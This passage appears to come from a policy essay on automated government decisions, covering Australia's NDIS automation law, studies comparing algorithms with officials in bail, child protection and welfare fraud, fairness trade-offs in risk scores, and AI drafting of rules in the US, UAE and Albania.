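| GDPR | Software may decide if a law authorises it and protects the parent | The use of health data must also have explicit consent or serve a substantial public interest |
| AI Act | Not covered if people wrote all the rules | If AI helps to assess eligibility, the duties on oversight, impact assessment and explanation generally apply |
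| Canadian directive | Software may decide at Level I or II | An official must make the final decision if the system reaches Level III |
| UK act | Software may decide, but the parent can ask for a human and contest the result | Software needs explicit consent, or legal grounds and a substantial public interest |

Only the Canadian directive would require an official to decide the disability case, and then only if the system scored highly enough.

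### Two Australian measures

Australia has gone further in one respect by passing a law that expressly lets computers make decisions involving judgment. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and costs more than 50 billion Australian dollars a year. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a bill to restrain the scheme's growth, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

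According to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the automation power in the NDIS amendment bill includes "evaluative determinations", in which someone exercises a discretion, makes an evaluative judgment or forms a state of mind. This is much broader than the description in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), which says the automation covers "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". The memorandum describes the bill after the lower house had amended it. The department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the government's later Senate changes and includes none on automation, so these provisions appear to have become law unchanged.

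The agency's chief executive must first write a standard operating procedure in the form of a decision tree, in which certain circumstances always lead to a yes and certain others to a no. For example, the procedure might always approve replacing a wheelchair with one of the same model after five years. The chief executive must be satisfied that a computer can identify each circumstance objectively and that the answer is the one she would have given herself. If the circumstances are not objective enough, a person must decide.

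The chief executive exercises the discretion once, for everyone whose file matches the decision tree, and the computer weighs nothing. Technocrats will like this, because people in the same position get the same answer and outsiders can read the tree. But discretion exists for cases that the author of a rule did not foresee. Courts in Australia and Britain have traditionally held that an official with a discretion may follow a policy but must stay willing to make an exception, whereas the word "always" in this law suggests that there are no exceptions.

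The law contains several of the protections Citron wanted. Only the chief executive can authorise automation, and she must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the computer does nothing an official could not lawfully have done. A notice of a decision must state that a computer made it. The chief executive can replace a result that is not "correct or preferable", and the agency's annual report must cover these replacements. The agency must also publish details of certain arrangements on its website at least seven days before they start, which lets people find out about a system but gives them little time to influence its design. Parliament cannot normally veto instruments like the operating procedure, although it can veto a minister's decision to extend automation to further parts of the scheme.

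Critics disagree with the government about appeals. Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026) says that the law removes the right of appeal. According to the Parliament of Australia's memorandum, a computer's decision counts as the chief executive's own, so anyone who could have asked a tribunal to reconsider an official's decision can do the same with the computer's. The law creates no new rights of appeal. The Human Technology Institute (2026), a research centre in Sydney, nonetheless listed "hidden limitations" on review among its objections to the bill. Santow and Sacher (2026), who work there, wanted the law to spell out which decisions are safe to automate. They thought the bill had too few safeguards for such a sensitive field, especially after Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

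The other measure, the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill, would apply across the federal government. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced it on 7 September 2026. According to her summary, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would provide openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review. It would also create a public register under the Ombudsman. Her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) cites findings that at least 23 agencies were using automated decision-making but only four explicitly disclosed it on their websites.

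The NDIS law limits computers to decisions where they can identify the relevant circumstances, so a computer may make a very serious decision if the facts are clear enough. In Chaney's summary, the limit depends on risk instead, so a decision to withdraw someone's night-time care would need human oversight even if it were clear-cut. The summary puts less weight on whether the decision involves discretion, which was central for Citron.

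Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* reports that the government is unlikely to support Chaney's bill because it is developing its own. The Attorney-General's Department, which is to lead that work, published a consultation paper in 2024 and was still consulting on a framework in September 2026. A smaller change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must start describing the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make with personal information (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026, *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation*). People who read these policies will learn that programs make such decisions, but not why a program produced the result in their own case.

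### Too permissive or too expensive

Humanists object that such conditions concede too much. People with Disability Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) asked Parliament to prohibit automated decision-making in the scheme outright. For someone who shares Susienka's view, an official's override comes too late, because the state has already refused a person without anyone judging her situation. An override also helps only if officials notice the mistakes, and experiments can test whether they do.

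Defenders of legal conditions can reply that the law can require a human decision where one matters, as Canada does at its higher levels. They can also adopt a proposal from one of their critics. People with Disability Australia's separate paper, *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), proposes barring automation in complex cases, in cases where the person cannot understand the explanation, and in cases where the decision would take away support essential to the person's health. A rule like this could let software approve a wheelchair immediately but leave a refusal of essential care to an official. This would address much of the practical concern, but it would not satisfy the Luxembourg Declaration, which allows no exceptions.

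The recent history of these laws gives the humanist a better argument. Britain loosened its restriction seven years after the GDPR took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems before they applied. A person who accepts automation because of its safeguards may later lose the safeguards and still be subject to the automation. A flat ban in an ordinary statute would be just as easy to repeal, and only a constitutional right or a treaty would protect her much better.

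Technocrats complain that the drawbacks of safeguards outweigh their benefits. Each assessment delays a system that might help people, and an official who checks every result may bring back the inconsistency that the software removed. Whether the complaint is right depends largely on the type of safeguard. Suppose an audit of a system costs $1 million a year, while an official paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to check a decision. Each check costs $30, however many decisions the agency makes. The audit costs $10 per decision at an agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year, but $500 per decision at one that makes 2,000.

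Large agencies therefore have little excuse for skipping audits, and Caputo similarly says that one evaluation can serve many decisions. But audits are designed to find errors that affect many people, and would probably miss a mistake in one claimant's file. Finding that mistake requires an individual check of the case, which is the safeguard that is expensive at scale and that humanists care about most. An agency could save money by reserving individual checks for refusals and cuts, since few people contest an approval.

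The technocrat also has to count the cost of going without safeguards. Santow and Sacher write that addressing the injustice of Robodebt cost taxpayers about $2 billion, which would pay for the imaginary agency's audit for 2,000 years. An agency should therefore not judge a safeguard only by the errors it catches in an ordinary year. Most systems will never fail as badly as Robodebt, however, so one disaster does not show that every safeguard is worth its price.

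## Whether algorithms decide better than officials

An agency has no reason to pay for audits of software that decides worse than its own officials. Technocrats think software usually decides better, and researchers have tested versions of that claim for more than half a century. Most studies compared how accurately people and algorithms predicted outcomes, such as who would relapse, miss a court date or end up in foster care. Far fewer checked whether anyone was better off once an agency had the software. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, because an official may ignore an accurate prediction or act on it in a way that helps nobody.

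### Formulas against clinicians

The oldest evidence comes from medicine and psychology. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and four colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared the predictions of professionals, such as doctors and psychologists, with mechanical predictions. A mechanical prediction uses a fixed rule to combine the facts, which can be a complicated formula or a points table on paper. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the professionals were clearly better in 6% to 16%. Experienced professionals were also less accurate than the rules on average, and professionals did relatively worse when their information included an interview.

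This supports the modest claim that a cheap formula usually does at least as well as a trained professional, though ties were common. However, a later review of rules for diagnosing disease, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), concluded that they are rarely superior to a doctor's judgment. No rule in any comparison both missed a smaller share of the sick patients and cleared more people of having the disease. Benefits offices face the same trade-off. An agency can always refuse fewer valid claims by approving more invalid ones, so software that only trades one kind of error for the other does not make it more accurate.

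Commercial software may be less accurate than a simple formula. American courts have consulted COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk from more than 130 undisclosed variables, for over a million defendants. According to *Psychological AI*, it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The comparison didn't include judges with a defendant in front of them, so it doesn't show whether courts should trust their judges instead. But it undermines the idea that a complicated tool must be accurate.

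### Bail and the missing outcomes

Sunstein's claim that an algorithm predicts flight much better than judges do rests on a study of New York City. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used roughly 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to release or jail someone before trial. State law required the judges to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, and tested it on cases not used in training.

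The model was harder to test than to build, because when a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether he would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem. A "label" is the recorded outcome a model learns from, and the judges' decisions select which cases have one. Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, release 700 and jail 300, and 105 of those they release miss court. Suppose software would also jail 300 people, but only 150 of them would be people the judges jailed.

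1. The software would jail 150 people whom the judges released. Their outcomes are on record, and say 60 of them missed court. Jailing them prevents those 60 failures and leaves 45.
2. The software would release 150 people whom the judges jailed. Nobody knows how many of these would have missed court.
3. The software therefore beats the judges only if fewer than 60 of these 150 people, or 40%, would have missed court.

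If the 150 behaved like people with similar records whom the judges released, perhaps 15 would miss court, and total failures would fall from 105 to 60. But the judges may have jailed them for something that isn't in the file, such as a remark about leaving the state. If 100 of them would have missed court, the total would rise to 145. No one can tell from the records alone which total is closer to the truth.

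Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem of missing outcomes. New York courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and simulated jailing those the model rated riskiest, until the total number jailed matched a strict judge's. Every outcome they needed was on record because the exercise only jailed people who had been released. Using the model, the strict judges could have achieved the same reduction in missed court dates while jailing only 48.2% as many additional people.

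Applying the model to every case requires assumptions about the people whom all the judges would have jailed. The researchers estimated that the model could cut missed court dates, which they called crime, by 14.4% to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it could cut jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing missed dates. The lower figures come from a worst case that in effect treats everyone in jail as certain to miss court. Random assignment makes these estimates possible, because lenient judges release many people whom stricter judges would have jailed, and the researchers can observe whether those people miss court.

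The study is strong evidence that judges misjudge risk. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court. The researchers also found that the model could reduce missed court dates, violent crime and racial disparities in jailing at the same time. But no judge used the model. The result comes from simulating a court that always follows the software, with data from before New York rewrote its bail law, so it doesn't measure what a real court would gain.

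### How predictable people's lives are

Whether a defendant will appear in court is unusually easy to predict, because the court date comes within months, the court records who appeared, and there are hundreds of thousands of past cases. Many public decisions depend on outcomes further in the future, such as whether a family will cope.

Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*, tested how accurate such forecasts can be. They used the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The researchers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent would lose a job. The teams could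 see the real outcomes for half the families, and the researchers scored the final predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

On a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables that a social scientist picked did almost as well as the best machine learning models.

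Technocrats can fairly object that no officials took part in the challenge, so it did not show that a caseworker could predict these families' lives better. Grove's results give little reason to expect that one could. The challenge's lesson applies to any person or software that intervenes in a family because of what may happen years later. The challenge also weakens the case for paying for a complex model that an agency can't easily explain when a four-variable formula predicts nearly as well. Agencies hold records on far more people than the 4,000 families in the challenge, and newer methods may learn more from those records. But better methods would not help where the outcome depends on events that have not happened yet, such as a factory closing.

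### When the better prediction gives the worse decision

Suppose an agency has time to visit only one of two children. Without a visit, the first has a 40% chance of serious harm and the second a 20% chance. A visit would reduce the first child's risk to 38% and the second's to 8%. The effect on the first is small because the agency already knows the family and has tried what it can. A perfect predictor of harm would rank the first child higher, but a good decision-maker would visit the second. To choose between them, the agency needs to know how much a visit would reduce each child's risk, which a prediction of harm alone does not show.

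The gap between prediction and intervention is one of seven recurring flaws that Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues identify in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024). They use "predictive optimization" for decisions based on machine-learning predictions of what an individual will do or experience, and they look for the flaws in eight real applications. They also point out that the people a system judges often differ from the people in its training data, and that developers often predict something easier to measure than what the agency cares about, which is a choice of values as well as a technical one. They conclude that accuracy alone doesn't justify such a system, so anyone who wants to use one should have to answer these objections first.

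Officials share many of these flaws. A caseworker may also visit the family that alarms her most when she could do more good elsewhere, and her experience also comes from past cases. So although an accurate score does not by itself justify a decision, it does not follow that agencies should keep the old procedure. Settling that question requires comparing what happens to people under each procedure.

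### Putting a score in front of social workers

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year. They cannot visit every family, and staff have only minutes to decide which reports to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial of a risk score for this decision, run in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022.

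The score runs from 1 to 20 and ranks children by how likely the agency is to place them in foster care within two years. It is based mostly on the household's past contact with the agency and does not use the new report. If you picked one child who later entered foster care and one who didn't, the score would rank the first higher about 76% of the time. That is a useful signal, but even a child with a score of 20 has only a 48% chance of being placed within two years.

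A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and teams of about five social workers could see the score for only one group. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but they noted it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which the agency's decisions could not distort in the way they distort its own files.

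Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, they scored 0.05 standard deviations lower. A brief software outage provided an accidental check. Children whose teams looked for a score during the outage and found none did about as well as those in the control group.

The size of the benefit is less certain than these figures suggest. If the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 5% of the time for the index and about 7% of the time for injuries. Grimon and Mills chose the six components before the trial but settled on the combined index afterwards. In their January 2025 version, they put the fall in injuries at 29%. Earlier versions also reported strong statistical evidence that the score narrowed gaps in harm between disadvantaged children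 and others, but that evidence depended on a software error. The corrected estimates still point towards smaller gaps, but chance could explain them.

The social workers achieved this while investigating about as many children as before and without picking high-scoring children more often. Yet investigators found injuries on roughly 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group, and the children whom teams decided to leave alone went on to have fewer hospital visits for harm. Teams' notes suggest why. Teams with the score wrote more about siblings, custody and what had changed since earlier reports. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff from having to piece together a family's history and left them more time to consider the new report in light of that history. They also suspect that staff were asking which children a visit would help, as a good decision-maker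 would in the example of the two children.

The trial shows that officials decided better with software than without it. Grimon and Mills could not test whether software alone would decide better than officials, because state law requires an investigation of some reports whatever the score. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if scores alone had determined whom to investigate, with the highest-scoring 30% of children selected. This estimate also faces the selective-labels problem, since nobody knows how a child whom staff left alone would have fared after a visit. Grimon and Mills made an assumption that favours the software: if staff visited a child whom it would have skipped, that child would have been no worse off without the visit.

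Even with that help, software alone did no better than staff with the score. The estimates slightly favoured the staff under realistic assumptions, but the difference was within the margin of error. Grimon and Mills claim more firmly in their abstract that staff with the score would outperform the software. The evidence for that is better on fairness than on harm, because the software would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children. A technocrat can reply that this was a basic model with a narrow set of facts, which the designers had limited partly for practical reasons, and that a stronger model might do better alone.

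A second randomised trial found a benefit achieved in a different way. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who received the score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Further reports of maltreatment then fell, and the study found no evidence of wider racial disparities. However, fewer reports are weaker evidence than fewer injuries. In Colorado, repeat reports did not fall significantly even though harm did, and Grimon and Mills consider them a noisy measure because they depend on who is watching the family. Foster care is also very hard on a family, so the extra placements are justified only if they really reduce harm.

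Outside a trial, a score may have very little effect on decisions. In another large western county, the case-management system could display a score only in morning meetings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this limitation to compare morning and afternoon teams in about 130,000 records. The score predicted which children would enter foster care within two years, while the staff's decisions about whom to investigate did not. Yet having the score changed those decisions only slightly, mainly for low-risk children, and the effect faded over time.

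This study is weaker than the trials. Haim and Vaithianathan's method requires knowing which meetings took place in the morning, but they did not have this information for meetings before the score was introduced. Their draft is also inconsistent about whether low-risk investigations rose or fell. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado score, although a developer has little to gain from reporting that such a tool hardly matters. Staff who fail to predict foster care may still be doing their job properly, because the law requires them to judge whether the new report describes abuse or imminent danger, which is not factored into the score.

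None of these scores could use the caller's account. A language model can read it, so a county that used one would be giving the software information that only the social workers had in Colorado. That might produce better predictions. It might also remove the reason that staff and score worked well together, since Grimon and Mills suggest that staff use a score well when they have information it leaves out. The results for numerical scores can't show which effect would be larger, so a county that replaced its score with a language model would need a new trial.

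### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Critics of welfare algorithms usually point to systems that governments built carelessly, but in 2021 Amsterdam set out to build one carefully. Its system, Smart Check, screened welfare applications for possible errors or fraud. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, the system gave each application a risk score based on municipal records such as addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier claims, and marked the high-risk ones for investigation.

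When tests showed that the system was biased, Amsterdam revised it and tried the new version on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that this ultimately led the city to scrap the system. The city's own team concluded that it was neither fair nor effective, according to a French version of the reporting published by SKOS, the Swiss conference on social assistance. Amsterdam also gave journalists several versions of the model, along with data on how it had assessed real applications, which few governments have done.

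In *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, Guo and Geiger (2025) ask whether welfare AI can ever be fair. Paul de Koning, who worked on Amsterdam's program for the city, saw it as progress towards a fairer and more transparent welfare system. But Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, thought it threatened welfare recipients' rights in a way that no technical adjustment could fix, as the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports.

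One failed pilot can't show that every such system will fail, but a failure is more informative when the pilot was carefully run. This failure also suggests that passing a test on old files is poor evidence that a system will treat new applicants fairly. Fraud detection suffers from selective labels too, because an agency learns about errors mainly in the files that someone investigated. If caseworkers looked harder at single mothers, the records will contain more errors by single mothers, and software trained on those records will flag single mothers more often.

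Suppose 50 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error, and a system flags 80% of those and 20% of the correct ones. It flags 40 faulty applications and 190 correct ones, so about five out of six people under investigation have done nothing wrong. Checking 230 applications at random would find only about 12 errors and put about 218 honest applicants under investigation. In this example the software finds more errors and investigates fewer honest people. But random checks spread the burden evenly, whereas the software may flag the same kind of honest person every time. Amsterdam's software did not deliver the gain in efficiency, so the city did not face a difficult choice between efficiency and fairness.

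A technocrat could argue that testing worked in the pilot, since the city learned what was wrong and stopped. She could add that closing Smart Check did not reduce any bias among the caseworkers who continued to choose whom to investigate.

### Where the advantage holds, and how to test the rest

Software has the clearest advantage when it applies fixed rules to undisputed facts. This requires no prediction, and an agency can test the program on invented cases before anyone depends on it, as Colorado should have done with its benefits system. Among predictive systems, the evidence is strongest for outcomes that occur soon and are recorded in large numbers, such as court appearances. In such cases, software ranks people by risk better than judges do, although the benefit to defendants and the public has only been estimated. In child protection, two randomised trials support giving staff a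 score while leaving the decision to them.

The claim that algorithms decide better than officials is not well supported for forecasts of how a person's life will go over several years, or for welfare-fraud scores like Amsterdam's. It is also unsupported for decisions such as how much help a person with a fluctuating illness should get. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about such decisions, so researchers can't measure accuracy until someone decides what counts as right.

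A trial could settle much of the dispute for disability claims where assessors can apply the legal standard fairly consistently. An agency would randomly assign claims to officials alone, officials with software, or software alone, with the same right of appeal in each group. Independent assessors who did not know which group a claim came from would re-examine a random sample of both approvals and refusals. Researchers would also follow claimants through records the agency doesn't control, such as hospital admissions and evictions, for long enough to see whether any benefit faded.

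A large agency could run a trial big enough to compare officials, software, and officials using software. If officials wrongly refuse 60 of every 1,000 valid claims and software wrongly refuses 40, the trial would need about 1,900 valid claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If officials using software wrongly refused 30, distinguishing them from software alone would take about 5,300 in each group.

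The group whose cases software decides alone is a harder problem, because the law may forbid such decisions, as it did in Colorado. An agency could reduce the risk to people in the trial by paying them all until an assessor had confirmed any refusal. The trial could not reveal a bias that the assessors shared with the officials and the software, so the agency would need some assessors from outside the system.

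## Whether the choices inside an algorithm are technical or political

Someone must decide what an algorithm should look for and which of its mistakes matter most before anyone can measure its accuracy. Technocrats treat these choices as part of the design and would leave them to people who understand data. Advocates of democratic control reply that a designer who makes them for a benefits agency is making policy, and that calling this "design" keeps the public from noticing. Designers make both technical and political choices. Filling gaps in a database takes expertise, and few voters have a view on it. A choice is political when people who agree on all the facts could still reasonably disagree about it because they want different things.

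### Target, weights and threshold

A benefits agency might want software to pick out claims for fraud investigators. The designers need a target, the outcome the software will predict. The agency's database has no column for fraud, but it may show which claimants a court convicted, which had to repay money, or which an investigator thought dishonest. Convictions are rare and leave out most frauds. Repayments are more common but include people who misread a form, so software that predicts repayments will send investigators to people who find forms difficult. The designers could also have looked for claimants who receive too little, but an agency that asks for a fraud system will not get a system that does this.

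A badly chosen target can do serious harm. Mullainathan and his colleagues found bias against black patients in health-care software that was meant to identify people who needed extra care. Its target was how much each patient would cost. Health systems had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software rated the black patients as healthier. The designers had used billed costs in place of medical need, which is hard to measure. Pournaras and colleagues think data-driven government is prone to this mistake because it overemphasises measurable quantities and may neglect things people care about, such as trust and solidarity.

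Weights determine how much each fact counts, as in the tool Australia uses to assess older people's need for care. Software that learns from past cases sets many of its own weights, but its designers still decide how much each kind of mistake counts while it learns. If missing a $200 fraud counts as much as missing a $20,000 one, and small frauds are more common, the software will mostly learn to find small frauds.

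The software then gives every claimant a score and flags those above a threshold for investigation. Suppose 1,500 of the 100,000 claimants are frauds, and that at the current threshold the software flags 80% of the frauds and 5% of the honest people. It flags 6,125 people, of whom 4,925 are honest. A higher threshold might flag 60% of the frauds and 2% of the honest people. That would spare 2,955 honest people an investigation and let 300 more frauds through.

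By keeping the current threshold, the agency accepts about ten investigations of honest people for each extra fraud it catches. A statistician can calculate that figure but has no special knowledge of whether it is too high. The figure may be acceptable if an investigation means a letter asking for a bank statement, but much less so if it leaves someone without money for three months.

### Equal errors or equal meaning

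Now suppose that half of the claimants live in cities and half in the countryside, and that fraud is twice as common in the cities. The software makes errors at the same rates in both places:

| | City | Countryside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds | 1,000 | 500 |
| Frauds flagged (80%) | 800 | 400 |
| Honest people flagged (5%) | 2,450 | 2,475 |
| Everyone flagged | 3,250 | 2,875 |
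| Share of flagged people who are guilty | 25% | 14% |

The designers can truthfully say that the system treats the two groups equally, since an honest person has the same 5% risk of being investigated in either place. But flagged people in the countryside are less likely to be guilty than those in the city, so an investigator who has learned from city cases that a quarter of flagged people are guilty will be too suspicious of those in the countryside.

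Catching more rural frauds would not remove the difference. Even if the software caught all 500, only 17% of the flagged rural claimants would be guilty. To remove the difference while still catching 80% of the frauds, the designers would have to halve the number of honest rural people the software flags, to 1,225. Flagged people would then be equally likely to be guilty in both places, but an honest city claimant would be twice as likely as an honest rural one to be investigated.

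These figures are an instance of a general rule:

honest people flagged ÷ frauds flagged = (share of honest people flagged ÷ share of frauds flagged) × (honest people ÷ frauds)

Suppose the software has the same error rates in the cities and the countryside, flagging 5% of honest claimants and 80% of fraudulent ones. The cities have 49 honest claimants for every fraudulent one, and the countryside has 99. The software then flags about 3 honest people for each fraudulent claimant it catches in the cities, and about 6 in the countryside. With equal error rates, and as long as the software catches some fraud, these ratios can match only if both groups have the same fraud rate or the software never flags an honest person.

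Alexandra Chouldechova set out this conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. A given score should correspond to the same probability of guilt in every group, guilty people should have the same average score in every group, and so should innocent people. No system can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same rate of guilt. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates.

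The conflict had already caused a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the two groups.

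The proofs show that an agency cannot meet every standard at once, but they don't show which standard it should choose. Equal error rates protect honest people from a higher risk of being wrongly flagged because of their group. That matters most if the agency stops payments as soon as the software flags someone. Equal meaning protects people from undue suspicion after they are flagged, which matters more if investigators treat the flag as evidence. Someone who mainly wants to recover public money may reject both standards and send every investigator to the cities.

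Experts can still help find out whether fraud is twice as common in the cities or the agency has just looked harder there, by investigating a random sample in both places. They can also build more accurate software, which would flag fewer honest people. But someone will still have to choose until the software stops flagging honest people altogether or the fraud rates converge.

### Unannounced law in the Social Security Administration

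A design choice in software can work like a law even when an official makes every decision. In the United States, examiners who make the initial decision on a disability claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). The software takes them through a five-step test set by regulation, using a series of screens with required fields, and turns their answers into the agency's official explanation of the decision. If the claimant appeals, that explanation is a key part of what judges see.

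In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, the data scientist Talbert (2026) argues that eCAT shapes how examiners reason as well as how they record their reasoning. For example, the agency configured version 9.0 so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision, but it did not amend the regulation.

This change probably prevented some wrongful refusals by blocking accidental use of Rule 204.00. That rule concerns people who can still do heavy work, and it generally leads to a finding that they are not disabled. But the change applied to every case at once, and the same method could block reasoning that favours claimants. A judge reading the file cannot tell whether an examiner considered an argument and rejected it or never had the option on screen.

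Talbert gives a stronger example, the software that Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to recommend whether to detain people. The agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases. The agency did this by reconfiguring the software, without the public notice and comment that a binding rule normally needs.

Agencies can answer that such tools merely organise the work, and American law exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure. Talbert replies that an examiner cannot adjust the software to fit a case, and proposes treating its design as a possible rule when three conditions hold:

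- Officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
- It restricts lawful lines of reasoning across many cases.
- That restriction carries over into the record that courts review.

An agency would then have to disclose the main features that influence decisions and consider whether a major change needs public notice and comment. It would not have to publish its source code or consult the public about a new button.

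The test suits eCAT, but it would miss some choices that are at least as political. Lowering the threshold in the fraud example would expose thousands more honest people to investigation, but it would not restrict any official's reasoning and might never appear in anyone's file. Caputo's proposed procedure for updates that amend a rule would cover that case better.

### Letting AI draft the rules

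eCAT applies a regulation that people wrote, but some governments also want AI to help write regulations. Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026), a report by ProPublica, describes the plan at the US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains carrying toxic chemicals. At a demonstration in December 2025, staff heard that the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model, could produce a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he told a meeting in January. By then the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

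Officials remain responsible for issuing any such rule, normally after public comment. A technocrat can fairly say that a draft binds nobody, but it does give everyone a starting point. If a draft requires pipeline inspections every seven years, an official who would have chosen five has to find a reason to change the number, and she may not look for one in a 30-day process.

The presenter also told staff that most of the text in the preambles of these rules is "word salad", which Gemini can write. But an American agency has to justify its choices to the public and the courts in the preamble. If officials pick the number and a model then writes the justification, the stated reasons may have had nothing to do with the choice, and if the model also picked the number, perhaps nobody knows why it was chosen.

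Wilkins reports in *Trump Department Responsible for Airline Safety Using AI to Write New Regulations* that Mike Horton, who used to be in charge of AI at the department, likened this to letting "a high school intern" write the rules. An intern's draft does little harm if experienced people check it carefully, but Caputo points out that the federal government is cutting its expert staff just as it adopts AI. Its agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact".

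The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In January 2026 its government published a white paper, written with the technology company Presight and the consultancy PwC, on what it calls a regulatory intelligence ecosystem. WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026) describes the main component as a "digital twin", a live digital version of the country's regulatory system. The twin would monitor changes, propose amendments to legislation, simulate their effects on the economy and society, and have links to enforcement and the courts.

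According to Nandkeolyar in *UAE introduces inaugural whitepaper on regulatory intelligence at Davos*, the white paper makes AI an assistant and leaves final authority to human judgment. That is enough for someone who only wants a person to sign the law, but a democrat also asks whom that person answers to. The UAE's Federal National Council, only half of whose members are elected, can advise on federal laws but cannot block them. Whoever chooses which social effects the simulation measures will therefore influence legislation without having to persuade an elected parliament.

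The government has since set a broader target. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* reports that in April 2026 the cabinet announced that within two years it would move half of federal government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. In June the country's prime minister approved a new authority for AI, data and digital government. The legislative system is still unfinished. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reports that in November the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, described the government as working to develop it.

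### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania appeared to go further still on 11 September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as minister of state for artificial intelligence, in charge of overseeing public procurement, according to the European Union's institute for security studies (EUISS, 2025). Diella, a digital avatar of a woman in traditional costume, had begun as a chatbot that helped people use the government's online portal. Rama promised tenders completely free of corruption. He has called Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody, and he argued for using software because it has no friends to favour.

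This is a serious argument in a country where officials have often steered contracts to their associates. But Rama also said his government was not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026). Under the plan that DESIblitz describes, the system would help officials draft the terms of a tender, set the criteria for bidders, fix a maximum price and check documents. A human expert would approve each result.

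Checking documents is mostly technical, but setting criteria for bidders is not. A rule that every bidder must have built three similar roads lowers the risk of an unfinished road, but it also shuts out new companies. A corrupt official could choose the rule because his cousin's company is the only one that qualifies. Using software does not remove this risk, because the person who writes its instructions may also have relatives to favor. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* noted that the government had not published details of how the system would work, so outsiders could not check for this kind of favoritism.

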